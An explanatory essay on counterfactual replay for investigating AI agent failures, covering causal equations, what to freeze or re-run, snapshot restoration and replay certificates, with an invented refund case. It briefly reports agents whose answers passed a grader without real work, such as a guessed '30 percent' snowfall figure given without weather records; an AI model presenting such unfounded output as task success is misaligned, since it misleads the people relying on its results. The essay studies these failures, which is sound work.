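# What to hold fixed when replaying an AI agent's failure

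## What a counterfactual replay of an agent's failure asks

Counterfactual replay is a way of investigating why an AI agent failed. An investigator uses the record of a failed run to restore the run to an earlier step, changes something there (usually one of the agent's actions), and lets the run continue to see whether it ends differently. Engineers use the method to debug agents, and researchers use it to test claims about which step made a run fail.

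*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Many current agents consist of a language model and software that connects it to tools, such as a browser, a company database or a payment system. The model reads what has happened so far and chooses an action, the tool returns a result, and the model reads that result before it acts again. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations, up to the outcome.

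An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next action. This rule includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the handling of invalid actions as well as the model, and it usually involves chance. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave a coding agent 150 programming tasks and eight attempts at each. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never. On the other 45, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, with nothing changed between attempts. A successful replay is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the change made in it caused the success.

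When a replay changes one step in a trajectory, it keeps the events before the change, called the prefix, and produces new events after it, called the continuation. The more common practice of reading the transcript produces no continuation. A person or a language model goes through the finished record and judges where the run went wrong, and may imagine a better run but does not carry it out.

### An invented refund

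In this invented case, a customer asks an online shop for a refund of 400 euros. The shop's support agent searches the refund policy, and the search tool returns an outdated page that permits refunds of this size, although the cap is now 100 euros. The agent sends a one-line summary of the case to a second AI agent that reviews refunds, and the reviewer replies "approved". The agent asks the customer "Shall I refund 400?", the customer says "yes", and the agent pays 300 euros more than the policy allows.

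Nothing crashed and no tool reported an error. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for debugging groups of cooperating agents, uses the word "failure" only for runs like this, which finish without interruption but produce a wrong or unsatisfactory result. Without an error message to start from, the investigator has only a sequence of plausible steps to examine.

### Four questions about one failure

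"What went wrong?" can mean at least four things in the refund case: which step caused the overpayment, what change would repair it, what the agent should have done given what it knew, and who should be held responsible for the loss. Reviewers often treat these as the same question, but an answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Researchers already define the cause of a failure in several ways. Who&When (2025), a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, defines it as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed. In the refund case that is the search, since an agent that had looked for the current policy would have found the cap. If a later component has the job of catching a mistake, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the run as recoverable until that component misses it. That makes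 the cause the reviewer's reply of "approved", at least if checking refunds against the policy was its job. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes a tool that searches for the first unrecoverable error, which is the payment if the shop cannot get the money back. The three definitions therefore select three different steps from the same facts.

A repair can prevent a failure without fixing its cause. A hard limit of 100 euros in the payment tool would have prevented the loss but left the outdated page in place. Ma and colleagues found that several distinct interventions could each rescue the same failed task, so they stopped scoring their system on whether it identified the "right" step. The system generates a hypothesis about a faulty step, edits the plan or an instruction there, and reruns the agents from that point. This turned 18 percent of failed trials into successes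 on one set of tasks and 28 percent on another. A success shows that the edit can work, but not that the edited step was the only fault or the main one.

The value of a repair also depends on who finishes the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, replaced single actions in failed runs and let different language models carry on from there. They define the net gain of a repair as

net gain = P(success | new action) − P(success | original action),

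where the same model completes the run in both cases. The subtraction matters because the original action can itself succeed on a second try. Suppose the reviewer would turn down the refund in three of ten reruns with the original one-line summary, and in eight of ten with a fuller one. The fuller summary then earns credit for 0.5, not 0.8. In one run in a simulated household, sending the agent to the fridge was the best repair at the opening step for a smaller model and at step 20 for a larger one, which already succeeded from the opening without help. Over a wider set of failures in the same environment, repairs that the larger model's trial runs had selected were worth 0.25 less in success probability to the smaller model than repairs selected with its own.

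What the agent should have done depends on what it knew, or could have known, before the outcome. The investigator knows that the cap is 100 euros, but the agent had a policy page that permitted the refund. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment is a cause of the death, but if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, perhaps he should not be blamed. A lawyer may answer that the danger is well documented and that the doctor ought to have measured the patient's blood pressure. Halpern suggests that actual knowledge bears on intent, and that what someone should have known may be the better standard for liability. Similarly, if the refund agent's outdated page carried an old date, a careful agent would have looked further. If nothing marked the page as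 old, it is much harder to say what the agent did wrong, even though a different search would have saved the money.

Experts disagree about what a correct run looks like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 failed runs, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote down the ideal action for each. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. They disagree partly because they expect different strategies. For example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable that they began by writing code.

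The last question, who should be held responsible for the loss, involves people who don't appear in the trajectory, such as whoever left the old page in the search index and whoever decided that the reviewer would see one line. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training, prompts, the software around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors by the agent, partly because different parties can correct each. A court would use its own counterfactual, the but-for test, to decide whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

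Formal definitions can also separate causing a harm from deserving blame for it. Halpern gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none knows which. Only that marksman causes the prisoner's death, but each bears a degree of blame of 1/10. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. *Responsibility and blame*, the earlier paper by Chockler and Halpern that introduced the measure, uses the person's beliefs before the action. In the refund case, suppose the agent ought to have seen a one-in-five chance that the page was out of date. Paying 400 euros causes an overpayment if the page is out of date (responsibility 1) and causes none if it is current (responsibility 0), so the degree of blame is 0.2. Whatever the degree of blame,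 the payment was a cause of the loss. Whether software can deserve blame is a separate question, but the same calculation works for the people who deployed it.

### What reading the transcript can establish

Most work on agent failures has concentrated on the first question and tried to answer it by reading logs. Who&When set the pattern with 184 failed runs, of which 126 are fairly short and come from automatically generated groups of agents, and 58 are longer and come from hand-built systems. Annotators read the logs independently, resolved their disagreements through discussion, and named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run. A language model then receives the log and has to name the same agent and step.

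The models of 2025 were bad at naming the labelled step, often doing little better than chance. Some of their errors were due to how the task was presented. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the longer runs rose from 6 to 24 percent. Newer models do considerably better, but they still miss the labelled step in nearly half of the short runs and most of the long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.4 percent accuracy for GPT-5.6 Terra on short runs and 39.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones, both with plain prompting. With Opus 5, the more elaborate method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 55.2 percent on the short runs but 29.3 percent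 on the long ones.

The remaining errors are hard to interpret because, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench*, a thin record and a weak method produce the same low score. The Who&When logs are thin, since they hold what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 percent of the cases a developer could not reliably locate the failure from such a log. On their own collection of 220 failures, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised step accuracy from about 17 to 30 percent. Zheng and colleagues found a different kind of shortfall, inside the models. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of one small model identified the labelled step in 47.6 percent of short runs, while the best of three prompting styles identified it in 14.3 percent using the same model.

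The labels are a problem too. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. In and colleagues attribute language models' poor reputation at this task largely to benchmarks that allow only one right answer. On their own benchmark, which gives credit for matching any of the experts' views in proportion to its support, the models score far above chance. That is a fair defence of the models as readers, but it doesn't establish whether the experts had found causes.

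Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even a skilled reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. In the refund case, the one-line summary was poor work, and almost any reader would pick it out as a mistake, but it may not have caused the failure. If the reviewer approves whatever arrives, a full page of detail would have drawn the same "approved". The transcript contains only one summary and one reply, so it is equally consistent with either explanation. This problem arises in practice. When Shen and colleagues restarted agents before and after the steps that model judges had blamed, the chance of success did not drop at 66 percent of those steps.

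### What changes when the run is executed

An executed replay tests the competing explanations. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the investigator draws a new action from the same policy at the suspected step, lets the run continue, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. For the refund, the investigator would return many times to the point just before the summary, let the agent write a new one each time, and count how often the shop still overpays. If it nearly always does, the wording of the original summary made little difference.

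Replay can also supply labels that do not depend on anyone's judgment. *Who&When Pro*, the 2026 successor to the original benchmark, starts from successful runs, repeats a prefix exactly and then injects a failure. This yields 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the error is known, but the errors are artificial. For natural failures, Chen and colleagues let a model re-run the system from the steps it suspected, and step accuracy rose only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Accuracy was still measured against the annotators' opinions, however, so the small gain is weak evidence of how well re-running finds causes.

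Execution is harder than reading because, once the agent acts differently, the rest of the record no longer clearly applies. Each of the alternatives an investigator would most like to try casts doubt on the next item in the record. If the refund agent searches for the current policy instead, the record has no result for that search. If it sends the reviewer a fuller summary, the recorded "approved" is a reply to a different message, and the reviewer might have refused. If it asks the customer "The limit is 100 euros, shall I refund that?", the recorded "yes" is an answer to another question, and a customer who expected 400 might well have objected.

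The mismatch can appear quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test in which web-browsing agents were barred from the action they had originally chosen at the first step. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only about a quarter of cases, and the wording of the pages they had reached overlapped by only about half. Two steps in, the runs differed too much for the researchers' planned comparison of internal states. Anyone who replays the refund has to decide separately for the search result, the reviewer's reply and the customer's answer whether to keep the recorded version or replace it.

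## Three ways to treat the rest of the world: frozen, re-run or idealised

Whether a recorded item can stay in a replay depends on what caused it. The outdated policy page was in the search index before the refund agent wrote to the reviewer, so a different message would not have changed the page. But the reviewer's "approved" was a response to that message. Researchers make this distinction precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each event from its causes and a random term.

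### An agent run as a set of equations

In the standard form, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) set out in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, each event V_i has an equation

V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i).

PA_i stands for the event's direct causes (its "parents"), and U_i for everything else that affects it, which the model treats as chance. Once the random terms have values, the equations allow only one history. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, write runs with several agents in this way, with an equation and a random term for every action and every state of the environment. The later part of the refund case becomes:

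- message := f(request, search result, U₁)
- verdict := g(message, U₂)
- question := h(message, verdict, U₃)
- answer := k(question, U₄)
- payment := p(message, verdict, answer, U₅)

The agent's message appears in its own later equations because the agent can reread what it wrote.

To ask what would have happened with a different message, the investigator replaces the first equation with a constant, the new message. This is the do-operation, written do(message = new message). The other equations stay as they are, so the reviewer still follows g but receives a different input. *Causal Agent Replay* lets an investigator force an action in this way, as well as redraw an action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or swap the model from some step onward.

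Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes what would have happened in a particular case in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the random terms from what actually happened.
2. Action: replace the equation of the changed item with its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the rest, using the inferred random terms.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with the equations X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z. Suppose the recorded values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The random terms U_X, U_Y and U_Z must then have been 1, 1 and −1. If Y had been 3, X would still have been 1, and Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Someone who drew new random terms, instead of working them out from the record, would get a range of values for Z rather than a single one.

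The first step can improve a replay considerably. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied a language model that configures a mobile network on an operator's written request. They wanted to predict how the network would have performed if the operator had made a different request. In 100 test cases, they inferred the network's random conditions from the record and then simulated the new request. The average error in predicted throughput was 0.15, against 0.28 when they ran the whole system afresh on the new request, even though the first method used a simplified simulator and the fresh run used the full one. They could check both predictions against the truth only because their "real" network was an emulator, which they could run again with the same random seed.

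Most replays of agents cannot recover the original random terms, so they draw new ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed runs, subtracts a baseline, as Liao and Liang's net gain does. The baseline is a placebo replay, which sends the original action through the same replay process with new random draws.

### Why the past stays fixed and the future does not

The do-operation changes only what comes after the altered item. The philosopher David Lewis defended the same practice for ordinary reasoning in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls the second argument "back-tracking" because it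 revises the past to explain the supposed change. He accepts that some conversations invite it, but holds that people normally keep the past as it was.

Backtracking would mislead someone investigating the refund. They might argue that only a more careful agent would have sent the reviewer the full order, and that such an agent would also have searched for the current policy. The fuller message would then get credit for a better search that it did not cause.

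Lewis's simple rule prevents this. The imagined world is the same as the actual one until shortly before the change, then differs from it only as much as the change requires, and unfolds under the actual laws. He says "shortly before" because an abrupt change can be absurd. A match lying a foot from the striking surface cannot be struck at that very instant. Similarly, if an agent's recorded reasoning ends with a decision to send one line, a full report placed directly after it fits badly, and the investigator may have to alter that reasoning too.

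Lewis thought the rule too rigid for a general theory because it excludes time travel by definition. He tried instead to derive the fixed past from a ranking of possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this derivation fails in many ordinary cases. The failure matters little for replay, because an investigator can adopt the rule without deriving it.

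Backtracking is useful in diagnosis because it directs attention to earlier conditions, even when it gives no single answer. In the small example above, suppose all three equations still hold and we ask what would have had to be different for Y to be 3. X might have been 2, which makes Z equal to 4, or only U_Y might have differed, which leaves Z at 3. For the refund, the same kind of question might lead the investigator to a prompt that never told the agent to attach the order. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that one can allow or forbid backtracking by choosing which variables to fix.

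Executed replays usually reuse the record up to the change, so the earlier steps stay the same. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deletes one of ten retrieved documents and continues from that step with the logged prefix. It attributes any later difference in the agent's behaviour to the missing document. That conclusion also requires the agent's later random draws to be the same in both runs, or enough repetitions to average them out.

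Lewis does not hold the future fixed in the same way. He discusses an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world where he presses it and the signal fails is much more like the actual world than one where the holocaust happens. Lewis answers that this later resemblance counts for little or nothing, and that stopping the signal requires an extra small "miracle". An investigator who changes the agent's message but keeps the reviewer's "approved" has made a similar extra intervention. The reply stays the same because the investigator fixed it, regardless of how the reviewer would have responded to the new message.

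### The three treatments and the effects they measure

For each item after the change, the investigator has three options. Freezing the item means repeating it exactly as recorded. Re-running it means letting the same source produce it afresh under the same rule, so that it can respond to the change. Idealising it means assuming the source behaved as it should have, whatever it would actually have done. A single replay can combine these options, for example by freezing the order's delivery status while re-running the reviewer.

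These options correspond roughly to effects that Pearl (2001) defines in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let x* be the original action, x the new one, Y the outcome and Z something in between, such as the reviewer's verdict. Averaged over the random terms,

- total effect = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]
- natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]
- controlled direct effect = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)].

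Re-running everything downstream corresponds to the total effect, in which Z responds to the new action. Freezing corresponds to the natural direct effect, in which Z keeps the value it had under the original action. Idealising is closest to the controlled direct effect, which sets Z to a chosen value z under both actions, because the investigator chooses the outcome of the intermediate step. The two match only if the investigator also sets Z to z under the original action.

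Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If the aspirin is frozen at its untreated level of zero, the treatment has no effect. The treatment works if the patient gets a set dose of aspirin either way, and also if the patient behaves as usual, since being treated leads the patient to take aspirin. Someone who froze the aspirin at zero and concluded that the treatment was useless would be wrong about its effect when this patient behaves as usual.

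Freezing is right when the question concerns only one causal route. Pearl notes that employment discrimination cases are about whether race or sex directly influenced the hiring decision. In 1996 a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". The applicant's qualifications therefore stay fixed, even if race or sex had earlier affected them.

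Triantafyllou and colleagues define both kinds of effect for agents. One lets every later action respond to the change, and the other keeps all later actions as recorded. In their simulated hospital case, a clinician follows an AI assistant's recommendation and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with 82 percent probability, counting the later responses of both the clinician and the assistant.

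### The refund with numbers

Suppose the outdated policy page carries a date, and we replace the agent's one-line message to the reviewer with the full order and the dated page. The reviewer approves every one-line summary of this case but rejects the fuller message in seven runs out of ten. The customer agrees whenever the agent offers 400 euros, and the agent pays if and only if both the reviewer and the customer agree. The original message therefore always leads to the wrong payment. The effect of the change is how much it lowers the probability of that payment.

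| Reviewer's verdict | Probability of wrong payment after the fuller message | Effect | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at "approved" | 1 | 0 | Would the fuller message have stopped the payment despite the approval? |
| Re-run | 0.3 | 0.7 | Would the fuller message have prevented the loss with this reviewer? |
| Idealised | 0 | 1 | Would the fuller message and a competent reviewer together have prevented the loss? |

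Under these assumptions, writing out the full order would not have led the agent to notice the old date and stop by itself, so the frozen result of 0 is correct for that question. But an investigator would be wrong to conclude from it that the short summary was harmless. The summary did its damage through the reviewer, and freezing the reviewer's verdict left that effect out of the comparison.

The re-run result of 0.7 is the one to use when deciding whether to change how the agent reports to this reviewer, but it is a poor measure of how good the message was. If the shop used a careless reviewer that rejected the fuller message only once in ten runs, the effect of the same message would fall to 0.1, even though the agent had done its part equally well.

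The 0.7 also applies to this run, but only because the original approval was certain and so revealed nothing about the reviewer's random term. Suppose instead that the term is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reviewer rejects the one-line summary when the number is below 0.3 and the fuller message when it is below 0.7. The recorded approval then shows that the number was at least 0.3, so the chance that the fuller message would have been rejected in this run is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Other equations could produce the same rejection rates but a different answer. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add an assumption about how the random terms work before they compute effects for a particular run.

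The idealised result of 1 helps assign responsibility, since it shows that the agent's fuller message would have given a competent reviewer enough information to stop the payment. It doesn't predict what the actual reviewer would have done, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the message, because the comparison changes both the message and the reviewer. If a competent reviewer would have looked up the policy anyway, they would have rejected the payment after reading the one-line summary too, so the effect of the message with that reviewer is 0. If a competent reviewer had to rely on what the agent sent and had no reason to doubt the short version, the effect is 1. The investigator therefore has to specify what the ideal reviewer would have done with both messages.

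### When freezing produces an impossible world

In the refund example, the frozen "approved" is unlikely but possible, since this reviewer approves the fuller message three times in ten. If the reviewer always rejected that message, the frozen reply would be impossible. The mismatch is even clearer if the changed action is to refuse the refund without consulting the reviewer, because the frozen record then contains a reply to a message the agent never sent. Even when the agent does send a message, the old reply may not fit it. For example, a recorded "please send the full order" makes no sense as an answer to a message that already contains the full order.

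The agent's history can also conflict with the state of the environment. A replay that edits what the agent sees but leaves the environment as it was measures a controlled direct effect of the history, given the actual state. But if the original error also changed the environment, the corrected history no longer matches it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination "off-support", meaning that the system could not produce it. For example, the edited history might show a refund of 100 euros while the shop's account still shows that 400 euros were paid out. To find the total effect of the error, the investigator has to restart from before it occurred, or change the history and the environment together.

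Such a contradiction can affect the result, because the agent may stop to query the mismatch or try to repair it. The replay then measures the agent's response to an inconsistent record. Long frozen stretches make this more likely, since the web-browsing runs in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* diverged quickly.

### Holding fixed what the change could not affect

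A natural rule is to hold fixed whatever does not depend causally on the changed action. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, defends a version of it with an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Lucky bets on heads while a fair coin is in the air, and he loses when it lands tails. It seems true that he would have won if he had bet on tails. Lewis's ranking of worlds does not imply this, because a world where the coin again lands tails and a world where Lucky again loses each preserve one fact about what happened. Schaffer's rule does imply it, because the bet did not influence the coin but did influence whether Lucky lost. If we instead suppose that Lucky swats the coin in mid-air, the rule no longer holds the landing fixed, so we can say only that he might have won.

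In the refund example, the rule holds the search result and the order history fixed and lets the reviewer's verdict change. If the reviewer still approves and the agent asks the same question, nothing that reaches the customer has changed, so the customer's "yes" can stay too. This happens automatically in Pearl's procedure, because an equation with the same inputs and the same random term gives the same result.

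Re-running can also give the wrong answer in the coin example. If an investigator tosses the coin afresh in every replay, Lucky wins half the time whether he bets on heads or tails, so a placebo comparison gives an effect of 0. That is correct about whether tails is a better bet in general, but wrong about whether he would have won this toss. An investigator loses a fact about the actual run by re-running an item that the change could not affect, and misses part of the effect by freezing one that it could.

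Some papers dispute the verdict about the coin. Goodsell (2022), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that people are wrong to infer from causal independence that an event would have come out the same. *Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021) also questions whether Lucky would have won. If they are right, nothing guarantees that the coin lands the same way once the bet changes, and re-tossing it gives up less than it seems to. Noordhof (2005), in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, discusses his own rival rule, which holds fixed whatever is probabilistically independent of the change. Schaffer objects that the chance of losing is one half whichever way Lucky bets, so the rule fails to separate the loss from the coin's landing.

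The LessWrong post *counterfactuals thick and thin* uses a wrong guess about a coin toss to show that statistics alone cannot settle what to hold fixed. If we change the guess, we can keep either the way the coin landed or the fact that the guess was wrong. Keeping the guess wrong would require the coin to land differently, which is absurd, but only a causal model explains why. An agent's log has the same ambiguity. "The reviewer approves the refund" and "the reviewer agrees with the agent" both describe the recorded run. If the refund agent had recommended refusal instead, the reviewer would still approve the refund if we held the approval fixed, but would refuse it if we held the agreement fixed.

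The rule therefore seems to assume what the replay is meant to find out. An investigator who assumes that the verdict did not depend on the message will freeze the verdict, find that the message had no effect, and treat the assumption as confirmed. Schaffer faces a related charge of circularity, because his rule defines counterfactuals in terms of causation, while Lewis and others define causation in terms of counterfactuals. He replies that each idea can still help explain the other, even if neither strictly defines it. That may answer the philosophical objection, but it does not tell an investigator which items to freeze.

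The problem is usually smaller in software, because the code and message logs often show which components could have received the change, which is what the investigator needs to know to apply the rule. The replay can then measure how much difference the change made. Hidden connections remain a danger, such as a shared database or two tools that draw from the same stream of random numbers. If a component can be tested, the investigator can check directly whether it depends on the change. For example, sending the reviewer each version of the message many times would show ten approvals in ten for one and about three in ten for the other, and the investigator wouldn't have to assume beforehand that the message mattered.

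## Restoring the moment before the decision

To test whether a different message to the reviewer would have prevented the overpayment, the investigator first has to restore the run to the moment before the agent wrote the original message. Restarting from the customer's request is a poor substitute because the new run may never reach that moment. The agent might word its search differently, find the current policy and avoid the mistake.

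Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, describe an agent that is told to sell 1,000 dollars of stock and sells 1,000 shares, worth about 190,000 dollars. An engineer who later sends the same prompt to the same model may see it work every time. Chawla and Koul propose recording the model's output and reusing it in the replay for every step before the change, even if the model might now produce something else.

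### What the record must contain

Most of an agent's software is ordinary code that does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. The agent's behavior becomes unpredictable where that code calls a model or a tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a program that saves the input and output of each such call, adding about 23 microseconds per call.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a replay system for groups of agents, which keeps a fuller record. For each model call, it stores the messages, the model's settings, the descriptions of the available tools and the response. For each tool call, it stores the tool's name, the arguments and the result. It also stores the task, the starting state, the software configuration and the order of events.

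A tool's input and output are enough only if the output depends on the input alone. Chawla and Koul note that a tool that reads a clock or a database doesn't meet this condition. The refund agent's search, for example, depended on which pages were in the index that day. If such a tool will run live after the change, the investigator also has to restore the files, databases and time it reads, along with any login credentials and the state of its random-number generator.

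### Snapshots and re-execution

One of the two ways to get back to the chosen step is to load a snapshot, a saved copy of the state at that point. This is quick, but someone must have saved the snapshot during the run, and it holds only what its designers thought to include. Loading can also fail silently. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the program kept using the databases it already had open in memory.

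The other way is to execute the prefix again from the beginning. SymTrace does this in four steps:

1. Restart the agents with the original task, starting state and configuration.
2. Whenever the software calls a model or a tool, compare the request with the next one in the record, checking both its position and its content.
3. If they match, return the recorded result without making the call. If they don't, stop and report the first mismatch.
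4. At the chosen step, add the correction to the request and send it to the live model. Everything after that is live too.

Stopping at the first mismatch prevents the replay from returning a recorded response to a different request. Chronicle uses a looser check that counts how often each kind of call occurs, so it misses two calls that have swapped places. Strict matching can leave fewer runs to study, and re-execution does not always succeed. Shen and colleagues, who measured how the chance of success changes along a run, could reconstruct only 70 of 94 trajectories.

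Returning a recorded result restores what the agent saw, but not the tool's effects. Suppose the refund agent had opened a case in the shop's database before writing to the reviewer. The replay would show the agent "case opened", but a live reviewer who looked in the database would find no case. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to runs where the live part doesn't depend on such a missing change, or where the investigator restores it separately.

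### What replay adds to rerunning

Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. For each failure, they compared three complete reruns with three replays that resumed at the step human annotators had marked. A language model judged that the same failure happened again in 67.97 percent of the reruns and 80.78 percent of the replays. All three reruns reproduced the failure in 41.42 percent of cases, and all three replays did so in 52.43 percent.

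The events SymTrace restored matched the record in all 1,608 attempts, so the 80.78 percent does not measure how accurately it restored the past. The agents took the marked step afresh and everything after it was live, so the run could still go differently. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but returned a too-many-requests error to the replayed one. Replay also had little to hold fixed in most cases, since 71 percent of them reused only two or three events. The gain over rerunning was about 10 percentage points in that group and 26 points where replay could reuse nine or more events.

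Complete reruns turned failures into successes within three attempts in only 6.90 percent of cases, and asking the agents to reflect on or criticise their earlier answer did no better. Even a success does not show that the rerun fixed the fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never obtained the weather records, but one rerun answered "30 percent" from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted it. When 54 successful runs were rerun a total of 162 times, 85 of the reruns failed.

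A single replay repaired 20.15 percent of the failures when a correction was given at a step that showed signs of trouble, compared with 3.73 percent when the agent got a general request to recheck a randomly chosen step. The experiment changed both the choice of step and how specific the advice was, so either could explain the better result.

### Identical snapshots that replay wrongly

Investigators often check a snapshot by computing a hash, a short code derived from all the data in it. If two restored copies have the same hash, their saved data are almost certainly the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether matching hashes are enough. They took 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference between two continuations from the same state had to come from the environment.

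In the main comparison, they restored five copies of each snapshot into processes that started with the same random seed as the live run. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

The cause was the random-number generator. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Suppose a tool fails whenever it draws a number below 0.05, and the seed gives 0.62, 0.03, 0.71 and 0.44. If the live run made two calls before the snapshot, it continues with 0.71 and 0.44, and both calls succeed. A restored copy that restarts the sequence gets 0.62 and 0.03, so its second call fails. All five copies make the same error, so comparing them with one another doesn't reveal it.

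| Compared with the live run | States that differed, 5 percent tool failures | States that differed, 20 percent tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| A second run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Prefix executed again, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the generator's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Saving the random number generator's position with the snapshot removed every difference. Rerunning the prefix also worked, because the tools drew the same random numbers again. A replay that returns recorded results without running the tools would not draw those numbers, so it could go live with the generator in the wrong position even if every recorded event matched.

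The final grade was the same in all of these comparisons because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded. An investigator who compared only outcomes would have thought the restoration was perfect. A language model might change its plan after seeing an extra error message, but the experiment did not test that.

Credentials can cause a similar problem. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of this 26-run gap came from printed expiry times for login tokens, and the gap shrank to 4 runs when they compared only databases and test results.

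A run that passes all these checks can still behave differently later. In one such run, the first method produced 20 different login tokens, while the second produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then had the program log out with its latest token and try to use an earlier one. The earlier token still worked in the first reconstruction but not in the second. This difference was not visible in the databases, and it would affect only a continuation that logs out.

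### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. Both runs continue from the same step under the same fixed policy, and the agent's history is unchanged, so a disagreement points to the restoration or to uncontrolled chance. The reference must be the live run or one rebuilt separately by executing the prefix, because restored copies can share an error. The investigator sets the required agreement rate beforehand.

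A claim about how this particular run would have gone requires the restored and live continuations to match exactly when they receive the same random numbers. If the claim is about how often such runs succeed, the success rates of the restored and live continuations only have to agree within a margin set in advance.

None of the earlier replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reported such a measurement. *Causal Agent Replay*, for example, proposes an "action-match rate" but gives no figure for it. SymTrace's perfect match on the prefix is not a substitute, because it compares recorded events and could miss a difference in hidden state.

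A certificate also covers only the kind of continuation used to measure it. A script that never logs out would have missed the problem with the tokens. A perfect score on a small sample can also miss errors. If the 24 states had been a random sample, zero disagreements would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Whether to keep the same luck

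Restoring the generator's position gives the replay the same random draws as the original run. In Morgenbesser's coin case, most people keep the coin as it landed when they imagine a different bet, which suggests that keeping the same draws is right for claims about a particular run. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, gives another example, in which someone narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of unpredictable events. The person's relief makes sense because the plane would probably still have crashed with them on board. If we redrew the events of the flight, the plane would probably land safely.

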